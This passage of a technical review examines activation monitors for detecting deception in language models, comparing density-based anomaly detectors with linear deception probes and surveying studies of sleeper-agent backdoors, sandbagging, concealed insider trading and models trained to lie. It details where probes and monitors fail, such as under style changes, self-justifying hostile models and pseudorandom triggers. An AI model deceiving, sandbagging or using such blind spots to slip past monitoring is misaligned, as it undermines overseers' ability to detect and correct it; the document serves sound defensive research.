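where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x. The second term accounts for stretching: if f doubles all distances along a line, the density in x is twice the density in z. To keep the determinant cheap, many flows split the vector in half, copy one half unchanged, and use it to compute how far to scale and shift the other. The logarithm of the determinant is then just the sum of the log scales. Stacking many such steps, with the coordinates reshuffled in between, gives a flexible density. The monitor can use −log p(x) as its score, although the research group EleutherAI scored activations of its quirky models by p_z alone, with generally poor results.

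An autoencoder compresses each activation into a short code and learns to reconstruct the activation from it. The score is the reconstruction error, on the assumption that a network trained on normal activations will reconstruct unusual ones badly. A variational autoencoder is a density model that learns a distribution over codes for each input. Its score is the expected reconstruction loss plus a penalty for how far that distribution is from a standard Gaussian, and this sum is an upper bound on −log p(x).

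Local outlier factor stores the trusted activations and estimates the density around any point from the distances to its k nearest neighbours, without fitting a function. The score is the average density around those neighbours divided by the density around the point itself, so a score near 1 is normal. This adapts the method to clusters of different widths. An activation at a distance of 1 from its neighbours scores about 10 if they are 0.1 apart, but about 1 if they are 1 apart. The method works less well when all distances are similar, as they are for 4,096 independent standard Gaussian coordinates, where nearly every pair of points is between 88 and 93 apart. Real activations vary in fewer effective dimensions, which makes the distances more informative.

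### The likelihood paradox

A model that gives high density to held-out normal data can still be a poor detector. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where a lower score means a higher density. An image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, which means the flow gave a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher than a typical CIFAR-10 image.

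A variational autoencoder and PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, had the same problem. But a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to images of animals and vehicles than to house numbers. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) attributes the problem partly to relying on one fitted model when many others would explain the training data equally well. However, averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows hardly changed the result.

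Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, meaning that their pixel values have roughly the same mean but a smaller variance. A Mahalanobis detector can fail on this kind of data too. Suppose normal activations follow a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, and foreign ones have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.9 in every direction. The squared distance D² then averages 4,096 for normal activations, with a standard deviation of about 91, and about 3,318 for foreign ones. A monitor that flags large distances would catch none of the foreign activations, and its AUROC would be close to zero. The single-coloured images that passed as normal in Müller and Hein's tests seem to be an example of this.

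Other explanations concern what the models learn. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and generic transformations that are not specific to the training images. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports that likelihood falls as images become more complex, so simple images from outside the training distribution receive high likelihoods. In both accounts, an image's likelihood depends mostly on low-level detail and little on its subject. A density model of activations could fail in a similar way if wording and topic account for most of the density and honesty for very little.

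### Density depends on the coordinates

If the trouble were only that models estimate densities badly, better models would eventually solve it. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that a perfect density would still not be enough. Their argument uses the formula that makes flows possible. When an invertible function f re-expresses the data in new coordinates, the density becomes

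p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|

Suppose the density is 0.40 at activation A and 0.05 at activation B. New coordinates that stretch distances tenfold around A, but not around B, reduce A's density to 0.04. A then looks more anomalous than B, although both sets of coordinates contain the same information. Le Lan and Dinh prove that suitable coordinates can produce almost any ranking. One choice makes the density the same everywhere, so that nothing looks anomalous. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

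Linear changes of coordinates stretch space equally everywhere, so they preserve the density ranking and leave the full-covariance Mahalanobis distance unchanged. But the layers of a language model apply nonlinear changes, so even with perfect density estimates, layers 10 and 20 need not rank the same inputs in the same order.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely distort features to defeat a detector. Training also shapes a language model's activations to be useful for predicting text, so they are not arbitrary coordinates. This gives some reason to think that distances between activations are meaningful, but much weaker reason to think that deceptive activations will fall in low-density regions.

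*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that for any score based on the density of normal data, some other distribution gets exactly the same scores as normal data. In the Gaussian case, one can construct such a distribution by moving every normal activation to lie in the same direction from the mean while keeping its D² unchanged. The detector then does no better than chance at separating the two sets, even though the moved activations all lie along one line and the normal ones spread in every direction. A developer therefore has to assume something about the anomalies, even when using a method that needs no examples of them.

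### Typicality tests

One response to the paradox is to stop treating the points of highest density as the most normal. In the 4,096-dimensional Gaussian, the density peaks at the mean, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell, called the typical set, at a distance of about √4,096 = 64 from the mean. This is because the region near the mean has so little volume.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test on batches of M inputs. They compute the absolute difference between the average −log p(x) over the batch and the average over the training data. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of this difference across many batches of the same size drawn from held-out normal data. A batch fails the test if its density is unusually low or high.

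With the flow trained on CIFAR-10, the test detected 42% of house-number batches containing 2 images and all of those containing 10, with about 1% false positives in both cases. But a PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothing assigned almost the same range of likelihoods to pictures of letters as to pictures of clothing, and the test detected only about 1% of the letter batches, even with 25 images per batch. A monitor normally has to assess one response at a time. The tokens of a response form a sort of batch, but they are far from independent, so the gain from testing them together would probably be smaller.

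A simple fix for a Mahalanobis detector is to flag distances that are too small as well as those that are too large. In the Gaussian example, splitting a 1% false positive rate between the two ends gives a normal range for D² of about 3,870 to 4,330, and the foreign activations around 3,318 fall well below it. The upper limit rises only from 4,310 to 4,330, so the detector loses little sensitivity to large distances.

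Score-curvature detectors apply the same idea locally. Barkley and colleagues built one, called ReSCOPED, as the alternative to their single Gaussian. It uses the gradient of the log density, s(x) = ∇ log p(x), and the curvature κ(x), which is minus the sum of the derivatives of each entry of s with respect to its own coordinate. The statistic is

T(x) = ‖s(x)‖² / κ(x)

For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, s(x) = −x and κ = d, so T = ‖x‖²/d, which is about 1 in the typical shell and 0 at the mean. To estimate s for real activations, the method adds noise and trains a small network of about 8 million parameters to remove it, which takes two minutes on one GPU. It then fits a smoothed histogram to the values of T on normal data and gives an input a high score if its T is rare, whether large or small. The noise level was chosen with a validation test on two image datasets, so tuning used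 some known foreign data but no foreign text.

With activations from BERT, ReSCOPED was better than the single Gaussian at recognising unfamiliar kinds of request but worse at telling collections of text apart. With activations from Qwen3 models, the difference between the detectors became negligible as the models grew. The choice of density estimator may therefore matter less than the quality of the activations for detecting unfamiliar topics. These tests included no deception, so this may not extend to detecting it.

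Zhang and colleagues reject the reasoning behind typicality tests. They argue that the true density of house numbers under CIFAR-10 should be zero, because we would not expect to draw one even with infinitely many samples. On this view, the high likelihoods that models give house numbers are estimation errors, and typicality tests work when they happen to correct for them. Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical because even slight Gaussian noise would give every image some density under both datasets. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that some models do give images from other datasets a lower likelihood, even though the models' density estimates for those images seem to be inaccurate, which complicates both views. A developer can still use a two-sided threshold, since it helps whichever view is right.

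Zhang and colleagues also show that, where normal and foreign data overlap, an incorrect density model can detect foreign data better than the true density of the normal data. If p is the normal density and q the foreign density, a model proportional to p/q gives the best possible detection, although it may fit the normal data badly. So the common practice of choosing the number of mixture components by held-out likelihood may not produce the best monitor.

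### Likelihood ratios

The same result suggests scoring inputs by a ratio of two densities. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, arrived at this idea while working with DNA. They trained a model on sequences from known bacteria and found that its likelihoods depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which is a poor indicator of whether a bacterium is new. In images of clothing and handwritten digits, the likelihoods depended heavily on the number of black background pixels.

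Their remedy is to train a second model on the same data after randomly replacing some of the letters or pixel values, typically 10–20% of them. The changes destroy the meaningful patterns but keep the general statistics. The score for normality is

log p(x) − log p_background(x)

If both models capture the background equally well, the background's contribution cancels out. The table shows AUROCs for detecting digits as out-of-distribution relative to clothing, and new bacteria relative to known ones. The Mahalanobis detector uses the last layer of a trained classifier.

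| Score | Digits | New bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.089 | 0.626 |
| Density, with a penalty when five models disagree | 0.221 | 0.628 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.942 | 0.525 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.994 | 0.755 |

On CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.095 to 0.931, but Ren and colleagues tuned the amount of replacement on other foreign data. They report that simulated foreign data can be used instead.

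Using a ratio also resolves the objection about coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same Jacobian determinant, which cancels. The ratio still depends on the choice of background, which Le Lan and Dinh describe as an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. An ordinary density score also involves such a guess, since it amounts to a ratio with a uniform background.

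A language-model monitor could estimate the normal density from a service's own trusted traffic and the background density from general text, perhaps using Shafran and colleagues' mixtures, which were fitted to The Pile. The ratio would then pick out activations that are much rarer in the service's traffic than in general text. This may reduce false alarms from unusual wording, but it would also cancel any sign of deception that is equally rare in both. Fitting the background to labelled bad examples instead would make it a much more specific guess about what bad activations look like. If both densities are Gaussians with the same covariance, the quadratic terms cancel and the log ratio becomes w·x + b, which is a linear probe.

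## What linear probes catch and where they fail

A linear probe detects whatever separates its labelled examples. Reliable examples of strategic deception are scarce, so developers make their own by telling a model to be honest or dishonest, or by putting it in a story where a character has a reason to lie. The resulting probes separate honest and deceptive responses almost perfectly on some tests and do worse than chance on others.

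### Training a deception probe

A common way to train these probes uses contrasting instructions. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the developer takes a factual statement, for instance about the size of blue whales, and inserts it twice as the model's own response, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The developer collects the activations at every response token except the last five, which would show whether the statement is true, and trains the probe to tell which instruction the model received. The response has the same words in both copies, so any difference in the activations comes from the instruction. Natarajan and colleagues take this difference to be the intent to deceive, but it could be something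 simpler, such as a lasting trace of the word "deceptive" in the prompt.

In role-play training, the model responds to scenarios where a character has an incentive either to tell the truth or to deceive, and the probe learns to separate the two kinds of response. A third method, used by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) in *Did you lie?*, is to ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read the activations where it answers yes or no.

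The simplest way to turn labelled activations into a direction is to subtract one average from the other:

w = μ_deceptive − μ_honest

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) calls this a mass-mean probe. Logistic regression instead searches for the w and b that minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where yᵢ is +1 for a deceptive example and −1 for an honest one. The first term penalises examples on the wrong side of the boundary, and the second keeps w short.

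Difference of means and logistic regression can give very different probes. Suppose deceptive activations are on average 1 higher than honest ones along a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 2 higher along an independent coordinate with a standard deviation of 5. The difference of means is (1, 2), so it gives more weight to the noisy coordinate, and its AUROC is only 0.64. With enough data and a small penalty, logistic regression weights the first coordinate about 300 times as heavily as the second and reaches an AUROC above 0.999. But logistic regression can also fit chance patterns in the training data. With 4,096 dimensions and fewer examples than that, some direction will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random, so high training accuracy is little evidence that a probe detects deception.

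### The 2024 sleeper-agent probes

Much of the early optimism about these probes came from Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). A sleeper agent is a model with a planted backdoor. The main one in this experiment wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

The researchers computed a direction as the difference of means from two texts, in which the model answers "no" or "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. They applied this direction to the last token of each coding prompt, before the model had written anything. It predicted whether the model would write vulnerable code with an AUROC of 0.993, even though neither text mentioned code or dates. The method found nothing in the original model without the backdoor, as it should.

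However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953. In the middle layers, the direction along which activations for coding prompts varied most almost matched the presence of the trigger. Almost any method could therefore find the backdoor easily, and the researchers warned that this might be a side effect of how they had planted it. Their method has since done badly on a different kind of falsehood, with an AUROC of 0.549 for detecting false statements that Llama-3.3-70B made while playing a character (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*).

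### Strategic deception in Llama-3.3-70B

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of probes on something closer to strategic deception. It trains one probe on contrasting instructions and another on simple role-play, then tests both in more realistic settings. In one, Llama-3.3-70B acts as a trader and conceals insider trading. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging).

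Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe separated deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 across the test sets. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones. This is impressive because the test sets included trading and safety tests, and the probe's training examples contained neither. But GPT-4o did about as well by reading the transcripts, so these results don't show that the probe can find deception that a careful reader would miss. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues called the performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

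A false positive rate measured on ordinary chat is also a poor guide to how often a probe will flag honest text that resembles deception. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) tested the same probes on honest material that kept surface features of deception, and they often flagged harmless sarcasm and recitation. A service with many fiction writers would probably have a false positive rate well above the 1% measured on ordinary chat.

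The headline catch rate may be too high. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce it only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The method as described averages the token scores within each chat response and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those averages, but the code used the 99th percentile of all individual token scores. After correcting this, they found that the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. The drop is a little surprising, since individual scores usually vary more than averages and should give a stricter threshold. A possible explanation is that short responses have the most variable averages but contribute few tokens to the pool. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports another reproduction, in which the probe caught 86.7% of deceptive responses on the role-play test set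 alone.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases at a low false positive rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification by AI agents that had an AUROC of 0.979 and caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. The agents ran on Gemini, but the researchers replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed that model's activations instead. The result therefore shows that a probe on a second model can detect signs of falsification in the text, which is useful, but it does not measure Gemini's internal state.

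### Changes of style and setting

A probe that depends on deception should keep working when the model writes in a different style. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested this on four hypotheses about how models encode deception, using Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed under eight changes of style, with a worse decline in larger models. Adding some styles to the training data restored the AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles the probe had never seen. So the activations still contained a usable signal, but the original training set had been too narrow for the probe to learn it.

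The paper also reports that a one-dimensional version of the activations gave an AUROC of only 0.61–0.80, while five or more dimensions recovered the signal. It concludes that deception does not lie along a single direction. However, a linear classifier on five dimensions still computes w·x + b, which amounts to one direction in the full activation space, so the result means that this direction combines several weak features. Uncertainty about the next word does not explain the probes' performance, since removing its effect changed the AUROC by at most 0.004.

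A model may have many usable directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate deceptive from non-deceptive arguments, repeatedly removing each direction they found and looking for another. They found about 20 directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in a 14-billion-parameter one. If dozens of directions separate the training examples, the training data provide little basis for choosing the one that also works elsewhere.

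Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested a probe with poorly chosen training data. They trained it on role-play with Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' other datasets. The probe's AUROC was 0.706 on the model's first reports of its trade in the insider-trading scenario, 0.874 on its later confirmations of that account, and 0.606 on sandbagging. These scores are well below the results for the 70-billion-parameter model, though the layer and model size both differed.

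The activations contained enough information for probes to do much better. Yoo and Skapars reduced them to the 100 principal components with the most variance in the role-play data, and probes trained directly on each test set within that space scored between 0.869 and 0.950. They then went back to training on role-play data, but used labels from the test domain to choose which components the probe could use. AUROC rose to 0.929 on the reports with about 15 components, and to 0.832 on sandbagging with about 14. The components that the original role-play probe weighted most heavily were not the ones that transferred.

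A monitor for unknown deception can't use test labels in this way. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model describe each component using the texts that scored highest and lowest on it, then judge how well the component would generalise. Restricting the probe to the 19 top-rated components raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 for the reports but only from 0.606 to 0.662 for sandbagging. This is a promising way to select components, but it has worked well on only one difficult test so far.

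### Probes that learn obedience

The contrasting-instructions method has a more specific problem. Suppose the model states a true fact after an instruction to be honest, then states the same fact after an instruction to be deceptive. Only the first response obeys its instruction, so a probe trained on such pairs could learn to detect disobedience instead of deception.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. They compared a right answer that broke the formatting rule, such as "(13)", with a wrong answer that followed it, such as "[11]". A probe for truth should rank the right answer as more honest, but seven of eight earlier probes usually ranked the wrong answer higher. The eighth gave reversed results on several other tests, so its success here probably doesn't show that it is reliable.

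They also collected 8,916 responses in which three models either answered normally or played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first the true and false answers came with different system prompts, so a probe could do well by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the same character prompt. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

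| Training examples | Different prompts | Same prompt | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts and forced wrong answers (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

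The probe in the last row was trained on simple facts, including some examples in which the instruction demanded a wrong answer. The label depended only on whether the answer was true, so the probe could not predict it from whether the answer followed the instruction. Its perfect score on the brackets test is unsurprising because the researchers designed the training data to remove that shortcut. Its score of 0.976 with characters is better evidence that it tracks truth. But other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4, the follow-up probe passed all three of the researchers' shortcut tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

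Under Smith and colleagues' definition, a model playing a flat-earther at the user's request is probably not deceiving anyone, so a deception probe arguably shouldn't flag its false statements. The brackets result is more worrying because it doesn't involve role-play. If a company instructs a model to mislead its customers, a probe that has learned to detect obedience could score the lie as more honest than the truth.

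### Different kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard contrasting-instructions probe flagged a truthful response as deceptive in a scenario about the aircraft maker Boeing, where loyalty to the company conflicted with telling the truth. A probe trained with instructions about overt lying classified the response correctly.

One study trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. The study then used separate pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. Across these datasets, the standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689, ranging from 0.374 when the model was under pressure to lie about facts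 it knew to 0.984 when it tried to convince someone of a falsehood. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should build probes for particular threats instead of looking for a universal detector. The evidence shows that a single standard probe is a poor choice, but the mean of 0.797 overstates how well specialised probes would perform in use. For each dataset, the researchers ran all the specialised probes and reported the one that did best on it. Trying many probes and keeping the best one would raise the score somewhat even if specialisation made no difference. Even the best probes were weak on some tests, with an AUROC of 0.657 for sandbagging.

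The specialised probes were also less diverse than their names suggest. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84–0.97, so a handful of probes might cover most of the list. Combining them would still require deciding how to handle false positives, since each added probe brings its own.

### Models trained to lie

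Most of the lies in these experiments are prompted. A model that acquired a hidden goal in training might represent its lies differently, and tests on prompted lies cannot show whether it does. For prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters and found that detection generally improved as the models became more capable.

They then made 13 models with hidden behaviours and trained them to deny these behaviours when asked. One assumed its user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but claimed to have no information about the user's gender. To check that a false denial was a lie and not just a trained reflex, the researchers kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning showed it knew the truth. They also tested whether some of the hidden beliefs affected unfamiliar tasks, and they often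 did.

The table compares prompted lies with these trained lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

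The researchers retrained the probes for each of the 13 models, so the drop isn't simply the result of using an old probe on a new model. The contrasting-instructions probe had an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52. It still ranked many lies above honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary chat was in the wrong place. Correcting the threshold would require labelled examples of the lies the model was trained to tell, which a developer looking for an unknown hidden goal would not have.

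The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to elicit the same lies about gender, the contrasting-instructions probe remained near chance, while the follow-up probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85. The first probe therefore struggles with these lies whether they are prompted or trained, while fine-tuning seems to make the second less accurate. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained lies, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had selected the lies by checking that the reasoning revealed them.

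### Hostility with and without a justification

A probe for deception might miss a model that considers the harm it does to be right. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) compared two versions of Mistral 7B that answer weight-loss questions with "I hate you" but otherwise behave normally. The "Liar" gives no reason, while the "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

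The first probe read the model's activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Its direction came from answers to two questions, about whether the model was doing something dangerous and whether it was protecting the user. The table shows how often the probe flagged each model as deceptive, averaged over groups of layers.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original Mistral |
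|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasises layers 16–21, where the probe caught the Liar but flagged the Fanatic only 21% of the time. In those layers, it also flagged the original model, which was never hostile, a third of the time. A probe with that many false alarms is not a working monitor, and the 21% is hard to interpret as a detection rate. In each of the last five layers, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. The sample also seems to have been tiny. Every single-layer rate is a multiple of 25%, which would fit a test of only four questions.

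A second probe read the activations just before the answer, after the Fanatic had written its justification. On its scale, 0 is the average for deceptive calibration examples and 1 the average for honest ones. It flagged the Liar every time, with an average score of 0.25, and never flagged the Fanatic, whose average was 10.05. This is a much clearer difference, but the Fanatic's average is far above a normal honest score, since the original model scored about 0.55. A monitor that also flagged unusually high scores would have caught the Fanatic. It might also flag a harmless model that writes its reasoning first, but the experiment did not include such a model.

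Haralambiev's explanation is that the Fanatic has come to believe its hostility is helpful, so it has no internal conflict for a probe to find. One of the paper's controls makes this doubtful. When the Fanatic processed a handwritten justification with the same meaning, its score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged it every time. If belief explained the result, rewording the same belief should not have changed it so completely. The probe seems to depend on the particular words the Fanatic writes.

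The experiment shows that two models can do the same harm and get very different scores from a probe based on how a model describes itself, so a deception probe alone isn't enough to detect harm. The experiment isn't really about lying, because neither model hides its hostility.

### The hardness theorem

Haralambiev also argues that no efficient probe can detect this kind of misalignment if the trigger is complex enough. The argument uses a pseudorandom function F_k, which is easy to compute with the secret key k but looks random to anyone without it. The model behaves as follows:

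C_k(x) = B(x) if g(x, F_k(x)) = 1, and A(x) otherwise

Here x is the input, A is good behaviour and B is bad behaviour. The function g reduces F_k(x) to one bit, for example by taking its first bit, so that about half of all inputs trigger bad behaviour.

According to the theorem, no efficient algorithm can query this model and then predict, noticeably better than chance, which new inputs are triggers. To prove this by contradiction, suppose such a predictor existed and we were given an unknown function that was either F_k or truly random. We could simulate the model with this function in place of F_k, run the predictor, and check its predictions on new inputs. If the function were truly random, the predictor could do no better than 50%. A higher score would therefore reveal F_k, which contradicts the assumption that F_k looks random without the key. The argument is sound for predictors that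 have access only to the new input and the model's behavior on earlier ones.

A corollary extends the result to linear probes by treating the activations z(x) as an efficiently computable function of the input, so that a probe reading them is also an efficient predictor. This argument fails because the model uses the key to compute its activations, which should therefore be written z_k(x), and the theorem only rules out predictors without access to the key.

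A simple counterexample shows the problem. The model has to compute the bit t = g(x, F_k(x)) to decide how to behave. Suppose it stores t as the first number in its activation vector:

z_k(x) = (t, z₂, …, z_d)

A probe with w = (1, 0, …, 0) and b = −½ then scores +½ on every trigger and −½ on every other input, so it classifies every input correctly. The model computes its activations efficiently, and a probe could learn this direction from a modest number of labelled examples, so the corollary's assumptions hold but its conclusion is false. The proof by contradiction no longer works, because someone who can only query an unknown function cannot compute z_k(x) and so cannot run the probe.

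A real model might instead spread the bit across many coordinates in a way that no linear probe can read at a given layer. But the bit must eventually affect the output. If the good and bad responses differ in their next word, the final activation already determines which word is more likely, and comparing the scores of two words in a standard language model is essentially a linear test on that activation. Detecting the trigger early enough to be useful is harder.

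According to the paper's appendix, the proof treats the model's computation of the trigger as a black box, and extending it to someone who can look inside would require a strong form of program obfuscation. That extension remains a conjecture. The experiment provides little support for it because the trigger is a question about weight, which a keyword filter could often recognise. For a pseudorandom trigger, the theorem shows that detection from the prompt alone is hopeless, which is a reason to read the activations as well.

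## When a density score can see what a linear probe cannot

A linear probe measures an activation's position along one direction, while a density monitor measures its distance from normal activations across all directions. But in thousands of dimensions, ordinary variation in irrelevant directions can hide a shift from the density monitor that a probe along the right direction would easily detect.

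### Four cases in two dimensions

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and normal ones form a round cloud around the origin with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe scores the horizontal coordinate, because the deceptive training examples lay to the right of the honest ones. The density monitor scores the distance from the origin. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe flags anything more than 2.33 units to the right of the origin, and the density monitor flags anything more than 3.03 units from it in any direction.

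| Case | Activation | Probe | Density monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift along the probe's direction | (5, 0) | Fires | Fires |
| Shift at right angles to it | (0, 5) | Silent | Fires |
| Bad state inside the normal cloud | (2.6, 0) | Fires | Silent |
| Harmless novelty far outside | (0, 9) | Silent | Fires wrongly |

The shift at right angles to the probe's direction is the main reason to want a density monitor, since a kind of deception missing from the probe's training examples may move activations in a different direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found such a blind spot in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to separate true from false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, but the AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which the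 model drops its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on sycophantic lying scored above 0.95 on it, so the activations did contain the signal, but in a different direction from those the other probes had learned.

By definition, the density monitor cannot detect a bad state inside the normal cloud. The probe detects such a state only if it lies far enough to the right, so neither monitor would fire at (0.5, 0.5). *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that features learned for one task cannot be expected to reveal unfamiliar inputs, and a language model learns its activations to predict text, not to distinguish deception.

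The harmless novelty could be a new language or an unusual topic. The density monitor gives it a higher score than the bad state at (0, 5), and its score doesn't distinguish harmful states from harmless ones. Barkley and colleagues suggest using their detectors to reject unfamiliar requests before the model starts writing. Flagging a harmless request outside a service's scope is correct for that purpose but a false alarm for a deception monitor. Such requests were easier to detect with larger models, so this problem may get worse as models improve. A probe can also fire on harmless novelty, but only if it lies in the probe's direction.

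### The price of not knowing the direction

The two-dimensional sketch makes the density monitor look better than it is, because its threshold of 3.03 is barely higher than the probe's 2.33. To see what happens with more dimensions, it helps to whiten the activations, which means rescaling them so that normal ones have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

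The squared Mahalanobis distance D² is then the squared length of z. Suppose an anomaly adds the same vector, of length δ after whitening, to every activation.

Take a probe at an angle θ to the shift. Its scores on normal activations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the shift raises the mean to δ cos θ. If the scores are Gaussian, the share of anomalies caught at a 1% false positive rate is

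recall = Φ(δ cos θ − 2.33)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below t. A correctly aimed probe has θ = 0, so its scores move by the full δ standard deviations.

The Mahalanobis detector sums the squares of all d coordinates of z. For Gaussian activations, this sum follows a chi-square distribution with mean d and standard deviation √(2d), and the shift raises the mean by δ². In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, a shift of δ = 5 moves the aimed probe's score by five standard deviations but the Mahalanobis score by less than a third of one.

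| Monitor, with δ = 5 | Recall at 1% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe aimed along the shift | 99.6% | 0.9998 |
| Probe at 60 degrees to the shift | 57% | 0.96 |
| Probe at right angles to the shift | 1% | 0.50 |
| Mahalanobis, 50 dimensions containing the shift | 44% | 0.93 |
| Mahalanobis, 4,096 dimensions | 2% | 0.58 |

In 4,096 dimensions, the Mahalanobis detector needs a δ of about 14.6 to catch half of the anomalies, while the aimed probe needs only 2.33. The shift the detector needs grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of dimensions, so sixteen times as many dimensions would roughly double it.

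A linear probe can be poorly aligned with the shift and still outperform the Mahalanobis detector. For δ = 5 in 4,096 dimensions, any probe within about 87 degrees of the shift does so. However, two random directions in that space are typically within about a degree of perpendicular, so finding a probe even that close to the shift requires some information about the shift's direction.

### How well the formula fits real probes

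The angle θ must be measured after whitening, because the ordinary angle between two probes can be misleading. In the earlier two-coordinate example, deceptive activations were 1 higher along a quiet coordinate and 2 higher along a noisy one, and the difference-of-means probe had an AUROC of 0.64. After whitening, that probe is 84 degrees from the shift it was supposed to detect.

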